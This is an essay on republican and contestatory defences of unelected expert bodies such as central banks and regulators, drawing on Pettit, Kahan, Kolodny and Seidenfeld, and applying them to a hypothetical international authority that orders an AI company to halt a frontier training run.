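# Republican and Contestatory Democratic Defences of Unelected Expert Bodies, and Their Application to an International AI Authority

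## Unelected expert bodies and the complaint that they are undemocratic

Democracies leave many public decisions to unelected officials, who set interest rates, draw the boundaries of electoral districts, license nuclear reactors and decide whether a medicine can be sold. Defenders of this arrangement cite the officials' knowledge and their distance from party politics, while critics argue that the public should be able to vote out whoever makes decisions that bind it. Some political philosophers, most notably Philip Pettit, argue that an unelected body can be part of democratic government if the people it affects can challenge its decisions before an impartial forum. Philosophers call this defence "contestatory" because it emphasises the ability to challenge decisions, and "republican" after an old tradition of thought, unconnected with the American party, that defines freedom as not being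 subject to anyone's uncontrolled power.

An expert body is a public body whose members are chosen for their knowledge rather than elected, and who decide or advise with some independence from politicians. Political scientists use a wider term, non-majoritarian institution. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, apply it to any governmental entity that has some specialised public authority of its own and is neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. The term also covers courts.

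The powers of expert bodies vary considerably. A central bank sets interest rates, which affect what households pay on their mortgages and what savers earn. An electoral commission draws constituency boundaries, a task in which sitting politicians have an obvious stake. A safety regulator such as the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, writes the rules for running them and can order one to shut down. International inspectorates usually have less power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, but they cannot close a plant. The agency's board, made up of member states, can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council. Much of the daily work of expert bodies is routine. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* lists decisions on social benefits, licences,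 fines, subsidies and permits, as well as audits of other public institutions.

Expert bodies get their powers by delegation, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet define as an authoritative decision, formalised in public law, that transfers policy-making authority from elected politicians (or the offices they manage) to a non-majoritarian institution. Politicians commonly delegate for four reasons. They may want to make a promise believable, as when a government gives up control of interest rates so that nobody expects it to cut them before an election. They may also lack technical knowledge, want to avoid the work of writing detailed rules, or hope to escape blame for unpopular policies. Escaping blame is hardly a democratic motive, so a decision to delegate does not by itself show that the public gains. The new body's freedom depends on how much power it receives and how much control politicians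 keep, for example over its budget or through a right to overturn its decisions.

Taking a decision away from elected politicians is also called depoliticization. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, uses the term for arrangements in which parliament keeps ultimate control of a body but gives up hands-on control. Critics use the same word for presenting a political choice as a technical one. A single institution can fit both descriptions. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation*, observe that decisions by central banks and regulators involve policy choices and distribute gains and losses. For example, an interest rate that helps borrowers costs savers money, even if the economics behind it is sound.

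### The complaint

The democratic complaint against expert bodies has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Those who make binding decisions have democratic authority only if the people bound by the decisions can choose them or remove them.
2. The people bound by an expert body's decisions can do neither.
3. So the decisions of expert bodies lack democratic authority.

The complaint does not depend on whether the body's decisions are good. A critic can admit that a central bank has kept inflation low for thirty years and still object that it is undemocratic.

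A version of this complaint prevailed in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not protect the commissioners in this way, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". The ruling probably applies to other commissions that bring cases, issue binding rules and decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter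 and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among them.

The case is about the American constitution, which has a single elected head of the executive, so it cannot settle what democracy requires in general. Even within American law the principle has a large gap, since the majority left open whether the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, stands apart because of its historical forerunners. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day the Court ruled against the administration's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, because the administration had not let her argue her case. If unelected officials lack authority because voters cannot remove them, a central bank ought to be among the first bodies to lose its independence, since its decisions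 affect every borrower in the country, even if the Court's legal distinctions may be sound.

A hypothetical case makes the complaint clearer. Suppose several states sign a treaty that creates an authority over artificial intelligence, run by a board of technical experts. The board orders a company to halt a training run, the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by exposing it to data. The company was building a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do at the time, which the board judges would be dangerous. The board publishes part of its evidence and withholds the rest, saying that the details could help someone cause serious harm. No such body exists, but if one did, the company could not vote the board out, and neither could its customers, its staff or the people in many countries whom the order was supposed to protect.

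### Three answers

Defenders of expert bodies give three answers to the complaint, which they often conflate. They say that experts decide better than politicians, that the legislature authorised the bodies, and that the people can still contest what the bodies do. Only the third makes the distinctive claim that Pettit and his allies need, but the first two are more familiar, and it helps to see where they fail.

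The appeal to competence has a long American history. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, traces it to Woodrow Wilson, who as a scholar in the 1880s compared public meddling in administration to a rustic handling delicate machinery. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, made the appeal more politely, telling an interviewer quoted by Texas Standard that independence lets commissions decide "on the merits, about the facts". Sotomayor's dissent likewise lists nuclear energy, the money supply and chemical hazards as fields where expertise should count alongside the wishes of whoever holds office.

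Gorsuch has two replies. The first is that policy almost always requires trade-offs between competing values, even when technical experts make it, and a doctorate gives no one special standing to settle those trade-offs. The second is that politicians do not reliably appoint experts. William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 precedent, was a former congressman whose main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and links to the timber trade. This second reply is an argument for better appointments. The first is more fundamental, and behind it is a simpler problem. Showing that someone would decide well does not show that they have the right to decide. In the case of the halt order, the board may know more than anyone about what the model could do, but people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about how much danger justifies stopping the work.

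Defenders who appeal to authorisation dispute the second premise. They argue that voters choose the legislators who create the body, so the people have chosen it indirectly. This was the dissenters' strongest democratic argument in *Slaughter*. Elected members of Congress and more than a dozen elected presidents had built or accepted independent agencies for most of a century, and unelected judges undid the arrangement.

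The strength of the argument depends on whether elected politicians can take back the powers they delegated. Thatcher and colleagues studied courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America, and found that politicians often attacked these bodies but seldom reduced their formal powers for long, and in many cases enlarged them. Politicians may have been content with the results, but delegation may also be hard to reverse once an institution is established. Gorsuch describes one such obstacle in Congress, which can delegate power to the executive by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to recover it over a president's veto.

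Treaties make an unelected body's decisions harder to reverse. Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that when the European Commission enforces competition rules, only the European Union's courts or those entitled to revise the treaty can reverse it. They borrow the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's idea that some bodies of this kind are trustees, with power to govern the states that set them up. The board that issued the halt order would probably be such a trustee. A national parliament might have ratified the treaty, and might be able to leave it, but it could not correct a particular order by passing a law.

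Those who appeal to contestation reject the first premise, because they think people can control a decision by challenging it as well as by choosing and removing officials. Pettit holds that those who think a decision does not serve the common interest must be able to challenge it "with some prospect of success", and to have it amended or struck down if they are right. He proposes this alongside elections, so that elected representatives author the laws and the people, singly or in groups, edit them. For the halt order to meet this standard, the company and others affected would have to be able to learn the board's grounds and put their objections to somebody other than the board, and the withheld evidence is an obvious obstacle to this.

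### Collective will or public reasons

Pettit thinks that whether a right of challenge counts as democratic control depends on what democracy is for, and he sets out two conceptions of democracy.

On the more familiar view of democracy, it is the means by which a people asserts its collective will. Like an autonomous person, a democratic people gives itself its own laws rather than taking them from a dictator, an elite or a foreign power. The referendum expresses that will most purely, followed by the election of representatives. Anyone who holds this view must regard depoliticization as a loss, because every power given to an appointed board is one that the people's chosen agents no longer hold. Pettit concedes this point without argument.

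On Pettit's preferred conception, the purpose of popular control is to make government act on public reasons, which he calls "public valuations". These are considerations that the members of a society all accept as relevant to public decisions. They emerge from ordinary political argument, as people learn which points everybody can be expected to recognise. General prosperity and the demand that nobody enjoy special privileges count as public reasons. "This would make my group richer than yours" does not, and neither does an appeal to an ideal that only some citizens share. Some complaints on behalf of one group also count because others can see their force, such as the complaint that a measure makes life hard for the poor or for people in the countryside.

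People who share these considerations will still weigh them differently. Pettit argues that when common reasons do not support a particular outcome, they can still support a procedure for reaching one, such as a majority vote, a lottery or referral to an impartial committee. This gives expert bodies a democratic basis in his theory. For example, citizens might disagree about whether a given training run is too dangerous but share reasons for leaving the judgment to a panel that neither the company nor its competitors control.

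Pettit gives two brief arguments for this conception in *Depoliticizing Democracy*. He says that common valuation avoids the puzzle of how millions of voters could form a single agent with a collective will. He also finds the idea that shared reasons should guide government attractive in itself, and it has the support of the republican tradition of the common good. Neither argument would persuade a determined opponent. One can speak of majority rule without believing in a group mind, and many people value the vote because it gives each person an equal say, whatever reasons they vote on. A board could also claim to follow public reasons while following its own preferences. If the board alone judged what the public's reasons supported, the complaint that it is undemocratic would still apply in full. The right to contest is meant to prevent this.

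The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *Democracy Schmemocracy* (1999) that the whole dispute over whether delegation is undemocratic depends on which conception of democracy one chooses. He calls democracy an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that it is complex enough to support several reasonable interpretations and that no standard usage decides between them. He distinguishes four interpretations and finds that the same act of delegation can look more democratic on one and less so on another.

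| Conception | Government is democratic when | Kahan's example of delegation that may serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Populist pluralism | its decisions match voters' preferences, each counted equally | none |
| Market pluralism | its decisions match preferences weighted by their intensity | rules that an agency negotiates with the groups most concerned |
| Dialogic civic republicanism | its decisions come from open deliberation on the common good | rule-making in which any citizen may comment and the agency must address the substance |
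| Communitarian civic republicanism | its decisions honour the community's shared values, even against its immediate wishes | a sentencing commission whose members need not fear looking soft on crime |

Pettit's view is closest to the dialogic conception of democracy. Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* is pluralist, since it judges the system by voters' power to punish and reward. On Kahan's account, neither can win by appealing to democracy as such. Anyone who calls a delegation undemocratic must first defend the conception of democracy behind the objection, using reasons that don't come from the concept of democracy itself.

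Kahan concludes that the democratic objection is vacuous, but he shows only that critics of expert bodies owe a further argument, not that they have none. Most voters have little time to follow the work of regulators, so a single elected person to blame may give them more real control than a right of challenge they will never use. This is a serious reason to prefer the electoral conception of democracy, and defenders of expert bodies have to answer it. They also have to argue for their own conception, because contestation answers the complaint only for someone who accepts, or can be persuaded, that democracy is about government by public reasons.

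The one limit Kahan sets is that a community cannot, in the name of self-government, vote to hand its sovereignty to a benevolent dictator, just as nobody can agree to become a slave in the name of self-determination. He thinks it hysterical to compare the delegations familiar in American law to that. But his reassurance does not cover an authority above states that can use partly secret evidence to stop private research, because that is not a familiar delegation. The example also shows why competence and authorisation are not enough. A benevolent dictator may govern well, and the people voted for him, but once he has taken office they have no means of holding him to their reasons.

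## Freedom as non-domination and the right to contest decisions

Republicans object to the benevolent dictator because of how they understand freedom. Roman writers used the word *dominatio* for a master's power over a slave, and they assumed that the slave of a kind master was still unfree. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* develops this idea into a general theory of freedom as non-domination. His demand for a right to contest decisions follows from this theory.

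### Domination and interference

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination in terms of interference. An agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading the person about it, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent, which may be an individual, a company or a state, dominates the person in that choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never uses that power.

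Older republicans called such power "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word to mean unchecked, not unjustified. An agent that interfered only for good reasons would still dominate people if nothing but its own will held it to those reasons.

Domination can therefore exist without interference. An employer who is free to sack workers for their political opinions may still let them say whatever they like at election time. Nobody interferes with the workers, but they can speak only because the employer allows it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who defined freedom as the absence of interference, compared a free person's options to open doors. Pettit replies that open doors are not worth much if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes.

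Interference can also occur without domination. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit gives the example of a traveller who spends too much on weekends abroad and hands their passport to a friend, with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. If the traveller asks for it on impulse and the friend refuses, the traveller loses an option but isn't dominated, because the friend is acting on the traveller's own terms. Pettit thinks a law can likewise restrict people without dominating them if they control the power that makes and enforces it.

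The degree of domination depends on how lasting the power is, what kind of interference it allows and how much trouble the agent would risk by using it. Republicans care most about choices that fall under the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house, trading and changing jobs, which everybody in a society can exercise at the same time. Under Pettit's eyeball test, people are free if they are secure enough in these liberties to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

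Pettit assumes that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on individuals. To complain of domination, the company in the halt order example would therefore have to show that the board's power threatened the basic liberties of its owners or staff, and not just that the company had lost control of a training run.

### Why a good official can still dominate

Even a competent and well-meaning official can dominate people, because domination depends on who controls the official's power, not how well the official uses it. The seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".

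Pettit also considers a ruler who is virtuous as well as benevolent. A merely benevolent ruler might treat people well because he wants history to remember him fondly, and might stop when he no longer cares. A virtuous ruler would continue even when it became difficult. But virtuous people can become corrupt or give in to temptation, and if this ruler did, his subjects would have no other protection. They are safer than the subjects of a merely benevolent ruler, but they still depend on one person's will.

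One could object that if the mere possibility of abuse amounts to domination, a check on an official does not remove it, because every safeguard can fail and even courts can become corrupt. The best reply is that an official who has to get past an independent court cannot abuse people simply by deciding to, as an unchecked official can.

In his account of legitimacy, Pettit imagines a committee, similar to an expert body, that governs a state and defends every decision with public reasons. Nobody could reasonably complain about the content of its decisions, but Pettit thinks it would still dominate the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide this way. The same would be true of a board of excellent scientists who halted only the training runs that should have been halted.

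Replacing the officials with a machine that has no will of its own would not help either. Somebody would have to install it, and unless later generations could remove it, they would live under the will of the people who installed it. Strict rules for individual officials are also not enough. Even if a judge who has no choice about the sentence does not dominate the prisoner, the state that the judge serves may.

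### The people as author and editor

Any government must have the power to interfere, so people can escape domination only by controlling that power. Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that they need to control it in two ways.

He derives two requirements from his view that democracy should make public reasons guide government. Government should find and carry out the policies that public reasons support, and it should adopt only policies that they support, either directly or through a fair procedure. Failing to adopt a policy that public reasons support is a false negative, such as leaving a dangerous product on sale because no party thought about it. Adopting a policy that they do not support is a false positive, such as a tax break that serves only a minister's friends.

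Elections guard against false negatives. Parties seeking votes have a reason to look for policies people will support, and voters can punish a government that abandons its programme. Elections are worse at preventing false positives, because a majority may vote for its own interests at the expense of everyone else, and well-connected insiders may hide what they are doing. Pettit relies on contestation to catch these mistakes.

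The people act collectively as authors, because an election combines their votes into one result. As editors, they can challenge a decision individually or in groups, without first persuading a majority. This makes contestation attractive to minorities, who may lose every election.

Protest can correct false negatives too. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who argued that Victorian Britain improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships because publicised abuses caused outrage, not because voters had elected reformers. But legal challenges usually need a decision to contest, and a regulator's worst mistake may be failing to make a decision.

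Pettit argues against government by referendum on the grounds that an editor can argue only with an author who has coherent reasons. His example has three voters and three connected propositions. The vote could, for instance, be about a reactor.

| Voter | The cooling system is unsafe | If it is unsafe, the reactor should close | The reactor should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
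| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can rule out such results for every combination of individual views. A party or parliament, unlike a large electorate, can meet to resolve the contradiction, although Pettit admits that representatives often fail to do so. The problem generalises one that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges, so it can also arise on an expert board. A board that decides by majority vote has to agree on a coherent set of grounds before anyone can test them.

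### How editors control what they do not write

Pettit distinguishes three forms of control by comparing the people's power to challenge decisions with a newspaper editor's power over articles. An editor who rejects or changes an article has interventional control. If writers expect her objections and deal with them before submitting their work, she has inhibitory control. She has virtual control over the articles she lets through unchanged, because she could have stopped them and so shares responsibility for them. Similarly, citizens may overturn a decision, deter officials from making it, or leave it alone when they could have challenged it.

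This control can be reactive or proactive. Reactive contestation works through people's responses to what government does, and through officials' expectations of those responses. It includes appeals to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, criticism by opposition parties and campaign groups, and street protest. Proactive contestation shapes decisions in advance, much as an editor sends writers guidelines so that she has fewer mistakes to correct later. It includes constitutional limits on government and duties to consult the public. Pettit also includes arm's-length bodies, arguing that they keep certain decisions away from politicians whose interests would distort them.

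Under this classification, a central bank counts as part of the people's editorial control over politicians, even though it also makes decisions that people may need to contest. Classifying it as a contestatory institution does not show that anyone can contest those decisions.

Pettit gives three preconditions for contesting decisions by argument. They can serve as a test for any expert body.

1. **Shared considerations.** All sides accept a stock of considerations as relevant to the body's decisions.
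2. **Transparency.** People can find out what the body is doing and how it justifies its decisions by those considerations.
3. **Trusted adjudication.** All sides are confident that the forum hearing challenges will uphold those that deserve to succeed and reject the rest.

A body that fails any part of the test is not open to this kind of contestation. Passing does not prove that people control the body, because they may still be unable to afford a challenge.

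Pettit supports the condition about adjudication with research by Tom Tyler and colleagues, who found that people tend to accept a ruling if they think the process was impartial, whether or not they like the result. This suggests that losers can trust a forum, but they might also trust a biased one, so the test has to cover the forum's actual independence as well as its reputation. Pettit makes a similar demand of elected government in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, arguing that those who hear challenges to laws must be separate from those who made them.

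### Legitimacy as equally shared control

Pettit's book *On the People's Terms* (2012) turns these ideas into a theory of legitimacy, which he restates in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. A state is legitimate if the way it exercises power over its citizens is morally justified. Legitimacy is different from having just laws, since a legitimate state can pass an unjust law. Citizens of a legitimate state may oppose laws they dislike, even by civil disobedience, but they should not try to overthrow the system.

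Pettit argues that a state is legitimate only if its citizens share equally in controlling it. They must have equal access to a system of influence, and that system must constrain the state in ways everyone is ready to accept. He reaches this view partly by rejecting the alternatives. Good results cannot make a state legitimate, because a benevolent dictator could deliver them. Nor can the merit of the rulers, for the reasons already given. Consent is not enough, because people can agree to be dominated, as when a foreigner in ancient Rome accepted slavery in order to live there. Staying in a country does not show consent either, if no better country will let a person in. Rousseau's proposal that the people should command the state through a general will leaves out those who don't share that will.

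Pettit uses the passport case as a model for life under a state and considers three differences between them. First, the traveller gave the friend power, while nobody alive set up the state. Pettit replies that states are a legacy of history, not something a dominator now imposes. Second, the traveller sets terms for one person, while a citizen shares the state with millions. Pettit replies that a citizen who demanded more control than the others would be trying to dominate them. The third and most awkward difference is that the traveller agreed to the week's notice, while citizens never unanimously agreed to the limits on their government. Pettit replaces agreement with terms that anyone willing to live as an equal would accept. Someone who rejects those terms may reasonably answer that living under them is not the same as setting them.

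No system of control removes all official discretion, so Pettit needs a way to tell whether people have enough control. He proposes the tough-luck test. Citizens who dislike a decision, such as the choice to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to see it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Pettit explains that an arrangement can pass even if some officials were hostile, as long as the system would have produced the same decision anyway. It can also pass if the residents wrongly believe that it has failed. But residents could hardly judge whether it passes without knowing which other sites the authorities considered and why they rejected them, so the test is of little practical use without transparency.

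Equal control is a stricter standard than the one in the 2002 paper. A few vigilant campaign groups might be enough to keep government to public reasons, but if legitimacy depends on equal access to control, it matters who can afford to bring challenges. The theory also applies to the whole system of government, including its elections, and not to a single board, so a good appeals procedure does not make an expert body legitimate if the state behind it is a dictatorship. Pettit adds that the people must be able to amend the framework in which they exercise control.

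### Whether an unused right gives control

Most people will never challenge a regulator, so the defence depends heavily on virtual and inhibitory control. Pettit concedes that only intervention has a direct causal effect. With the other forms, people have control because officials would have acted differently if people's views had been different.

Republicans have a good reason to say that citizens have control when they can contest decisions, even if they don't use that power. They already hold that a kindly master controls a slave even when he does nothing, because he could step in at any time.

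The comparison also shows how much power citizens would need to control an agency. On Pettit's definition, a master can interfere with little difficulty or danger, and must know that he can. By the same standard, people do not control an agency through a right of appeal they have never heard of, or one that would take five years and all their savings to use.

An editor who lets an article through has usually read it, but citizens who don't contest a technical ruling may have missed it or failed to understand it, rather than approved of it. Pettit's best answer is that journalists, opposition politicians and campaign groups can keep watch for everyone else. He thinks campaign groups may do this better than elected representatives, because the groups need popular support to survive. This scrutiny makes it more likely that someone would object to a bad decision. But a body that worries only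 about organised critics may learn to avoid upsetting them, and people with no organisation would have little influence over it.

### Whether challengers are only petitioners

American colonists complained about the Stamp Act, a British tax, and Parliament withdrew it in 1766. At the same time, Parliament passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. Pettit tells the story to show that a master who treats people gently still dominates them. It also shows that people can contest a decision and win while still depending on the will of those who made it. Parliament judged the complaint against its own law and could have rejected it.

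Contestation, as Pettit describes it, differs from petitioning because an impartial forum hears the challenge and can force a change. The objection that challengers are only petitioners therefore doesn't apply to a body whose decisions an independent tribunal can overturn, but it does apply to one that invites comments and decides for itself whether to act on them.

Even a strong tribunal gives people less control than a vote does. Public reasons may rule out both ignoring a danger and banning a whole industry, but leave open several levels of caution in between, and somebody has to choose one. A challenger can argue that the choice is indefensible, but has no grounds for complaint if it is one of several defensible options. Voters, by contrast, can replace a politician simply because they prefer a different option. The tribunal's members also have power that someone must check. Republicans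 traditionally answer with a mixed constitution, in which several authorities check one another and all of them face elections and public challenge.

Within a state, Pettit wants voters to choose the authorities with general powers, and other officials to have narrow tasks and be constrained by transparency and accountability. He thinks elections remind people of their power and give sincere participants a reason to defend free speech, free association and access to information, which people who contest decisions also need. If this is right, contestation may weaken where elections disappear. Pettit is more optimistic about international bodies, where he thinks other arrangements could serve many of the same purposes as elections.

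### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) argues that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with being in another's power. As Pettit reports Kolodny's view, people's real complaint is about subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. People can be subordinate because someone has power over them, because they have less power than others over third parties, or because they receive less respect for no good reason. Subordination is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

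Kolodny thinks only an individual can be another individual's superior, so an agency cannot subordinate anyone, although the people who run it can. He proposes several conditions under which officials avoid this: impersonal reasons justify their power and guide how they use it, their decisions also apply to themselves, and they answer to citizens, who have equal influence over what they do. But he leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary. If he is right, a public-spirited board that accounted for its decisions might be acceptable with much less popular control than Pettit demands.

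Pettit replies that it is unclear whether Kolodny's conditions are limits that citizens impose or standards that officials should choose to meet. If officials can end subordination by choosing to behave well, people again depend on the officials' goodwill. He makes a similar point about Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. He argues that, on Kolodny's view, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having the power. Anyone who thinks Nora would still have a complaint has reason to prefer non-domination as the ideal.

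Kolodny also argues that nobody could ever achieve non-domination. If people are dominated whenever others could interfere with them, then everyone is always dominated, because others could always join forces against them. Pettit answers that an existing agent's power to interfere differs from the possibility that such an agent might come into being. Hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up. If they did not know that they shared these attitudes, they would not yet have the power to act together. Kolodny responds that they would probably find out. Pettit accepts this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise. The distinction seems right, but the customer would still have reason to worry.

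Kolodny raises a related objection to democratic control itself. He argues that a people strong enough to check the state could also dominate any individual, if only by lifting the check and letting the state attack. Pettit answers that the people are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, such as voting and bringing challenges, and cannot make whatever new plan they like. He compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. The comparison works less well for elections, because a majority can use its ordinary votes to install a government that has promised to persecute a minority. Pettit has to rely on entrenched rights and independent courts to prevent this, so the strength of his reply depends on the strength of those protections.

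Neither of Kolodny's arguments about the people's latent power excuses an expert body, because a board with staff and the legal power to issue orders is already an agent and can make new plans as circumstances change. Pettit thinks even a team with a few fixed plans can dominate people. His example is a group of lifeguards, who would dominate the bathers on their beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

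## The republican argument for taking some decisions away from politicians

A board with enough power can dominate people, so republicans need a good reason to create one. Pettit's reason is that elected politicians will decide some questions on grounds that public reasons do not support. His argument in *Depoliticizing Democracy* has four steps.

1. Government should decide by deliberating about the common good.
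2. On some questions, politicians who need votes have strong incentives to decide on other grounds.
3. A body at arm's length from politicians does not have those incentives, and will keep closer to the common good.
4. Parliament can keep ultimate control of such a body, so creating one is compatible with democracy.

Pettit spends most of the argument on examples of politicians' incentives. He offers very little evidence on the empirical question of whether an arm's-length body would do better.

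### Four ways that elections distort decisions

**Electoral self-interest.** Politicians who sincerely want to serve the community may still want to be re-elected, so Pettit applies to them the legal maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Legislators who draw electoral boundaries help choose the voters who will decide whether they keep their jobs, so many countries give the task to a commission. The commission has to justify its boundaries by strict guidelines that all parties have accepted, and it can expect an outcry if it fails. Pettit defends independent central banks on the same grounds.

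Pettit's more original example is spending in marginal seats, where a small swing in votes changes the winner. A government choosing which of two towns should get a new hospital has a reason to favour the marginal one, regardless of need. Pettit suggests a commission that would review, and might have to approve, any large item of spending that benefits marginal constituencies. He does not work out who would sit on it. It would have much wider power than a boundary commission, because deciding which town most needs a hospital is ordinary politics. It would also make large public projects harder to get for people who live in marginal constituencies.

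**Popular passion.** Suppose a country gives many offenders community service instead of prison, and the policy keeps crime low. Sooner or later someone sentenced to community service will commit a horrific crime that prison would have prevented. A politician who denounces the policy can count on public anger and press coverage, and may win a change that sends many more people to prison without reducing crime. Pettit calls this the "tyranny of the avengers", a phrase he takes from Montesquieu.

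Pettit's real example is the American presidential election of 1988. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, was governor of Massachusetts, which had lighter sentencing than many states and compared well with them on crime. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to a crime that a prisoner called Willie Horton had committed while on temporary release under a Massachusetts programme. Pettit thinks this arguably cost Dukakis the initiative, and that politicians around the world learned never to let anyone outdo them in expressing horror at crime.

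But public anger can be justified. Pettit's account of how scandals affect sentencing draws on MacDonagh's history of Victorian reform, which Pettit uses elsewhere to show that outrage can do good. In both cases, a publicised horror angers people and politicians respond. The cases differ in whether the response does more good than harm, and people may not know that until later. A victim's family might say that the state released a man it had reason to think dangerous. Others can see why that complaint matters, so it counts as a public reason on Pettit's definition, and a commission would be wrong to dismiss it as passion.

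**Moralism.** Pettit's third example is a community that permits regulated brothels and bans soliciting on the street. Most people there think prostitution is wrong, but Pettit assumes that regulation serves the common good better than a ban, which would leave prostitutes without legal protection from abuse and less able to guard against disease. A politician can still gain by asking voters whether they approve of prostitution. Pettit cites Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky to explain why voters respond to the moral question and not the practical one. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people can use it to express an ideal without expecting to bring about the consequences. He thinks the politics of addictive drugs works the same way.

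The example depends heavily on the assumption that opponents of legal prostitution are only expressing a private ideal. Some of them argue that it harms the women who sell sex, including those in regulated brothels, and everyone has reason to consider that harm. A commission told to set moral ideals aside would first have to decide which objections were moral ideals, and that is part of what the two sides disagree about.

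**Sectional interest.** Pettit uses the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a new airport would be worth £20 to each of a million travellers and would cost each of 2,000 nearby households £5,000. The gains come to £20 million and the losses to £10 million. But no traveller will campaign for £20, especially if others might do the work, while the households each have a lot to lose and are few enough to organise. Politicians who listen to whoever lobbies hardest will therefore hear mostly from the households. Pettit sees the same problem in disputes over where to put main roads, prisons and public utilities.

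For these disputes he recommends a deliberative poll, which would show the government what a random sample of citizens thought after briefing and discussion. This seems wiser than a ruling by experts, because the lobby may have the better case. Losing £5,000 can seriously hurt a household, and it may be unfair to make a few people pay even though the total gains are larger.

### What parliament gives up and what it keeps

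Pettit's sentencing commission would include representatives of relevant expertise, relevant opinion and the people as a whole. It would set guidelines, monitor changes in practice and judge those changes by their total benefits and drawbacks for the community. A similar body would advise on which widely disapproved-of activities should be legal and how to regulate them. Parliament would keep what Pettit calls "hands-off" control of both bodies. It could presumably abolish either one or change its remit, but would not decide individual questions itself.

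Even under this arrangement, a party that can win votes by attacking a light sentence can also win them by attacking the commission that recommended it, and parliament can then overrule the commission. The commission's distance from parliament may still help, because a minister can favour a marginal town quietly, whereas a parliament that overrules a commission must do so publicly, despite the reasons the commission has already given.

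### Seidenfeld's case for agencies

Pettit would take particular decisions away from politicians where he can point to a specific temptation they face. Seidenfeld's *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992) argues more broadly that American agencies should have wide discretion to make policy, because they offer the best hope of basing decisions on open deliberation about the common good instead of bargains between interest groups.

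He rejects the older view that agencies merely carry out what Congress has decided. The law required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, to keep toxic substances in workplaces at the lowest feasible levels. Strict enforcement would often have cost a great deal for a small reduction in risk, so the agency declined to start setting standards for many substances. In effect, it changed the policy without a change in the statute. If agencies make political choices, their defenders have to explain why agencies are fit to make them.

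Seidenfeld explains this by comparing agencies with Congress and the courts. In his view, Congress is too responsive to organised interests. Its committees trade votes and strike bargains before most members see a bill, and he cites a finding that in 1977 representatives spent an average of eleven minutes a day studying legislation. Judges face no electoral pressure, but they have little means of learning what the public values and can rule only on disputes that litigants bring. Going to court is also expensive, and each side argues for its own interest. Agencies fall between the two, since they answer to Congress, the president and the courts, but their career staff hold their jobs because of their professional knowledge.

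The organisation of an agency matters too. A lobbyist has to persuade a professional that a proposal serves some public goal, and offices with different outlooks then have to persuade one another. When the Environmental Protection Agency was deciding how to limit sulphur from burning coal, one office took the environmental side and another the economic side. Together they proposed a simple ceiling on emissions, which would have cut pollution more than the rule the agency finally adopted and would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff's deliberation worked, but backers of coal from the eastern states then put political pressure on the heads of the agency, who gave in and rejected the proposal.

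Seidenfeld's most successful example is the closure of military bases. The public, experts and officials agreed that the United States should close some bases, but Congress could not do it because too many members refused to accept a closure in their own district. A special commission managed it. Seidenfeld adds in a footnote that the legal scholar Michael Fitts had implied the commission may have succeeded because its proceedings were somewhat closed. If Fitts was right, the case supports insulating decisions from politicians, but not the open deliberation that Seidenfeld thinks justifies doing so.

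He does not claim that the agencies of his time met his standard. In his view they would need procedures such as these:

- The agency consults the public before it has drafted a policy, so that well-connected groups do not settle it first.
- It discloses its data and staff analysis, and lets participants answer one another's comments.
- Members of Congress and White House staff reveal their dealings with the agency.
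- The government pays the costs of groups that succeed in changing a policy, since people with small individual stakes rarely organise by themselves.
- Courts check that the agency has answered the significant objections and explained persuasively how its decision serves the public, without imposing a policy of their own.

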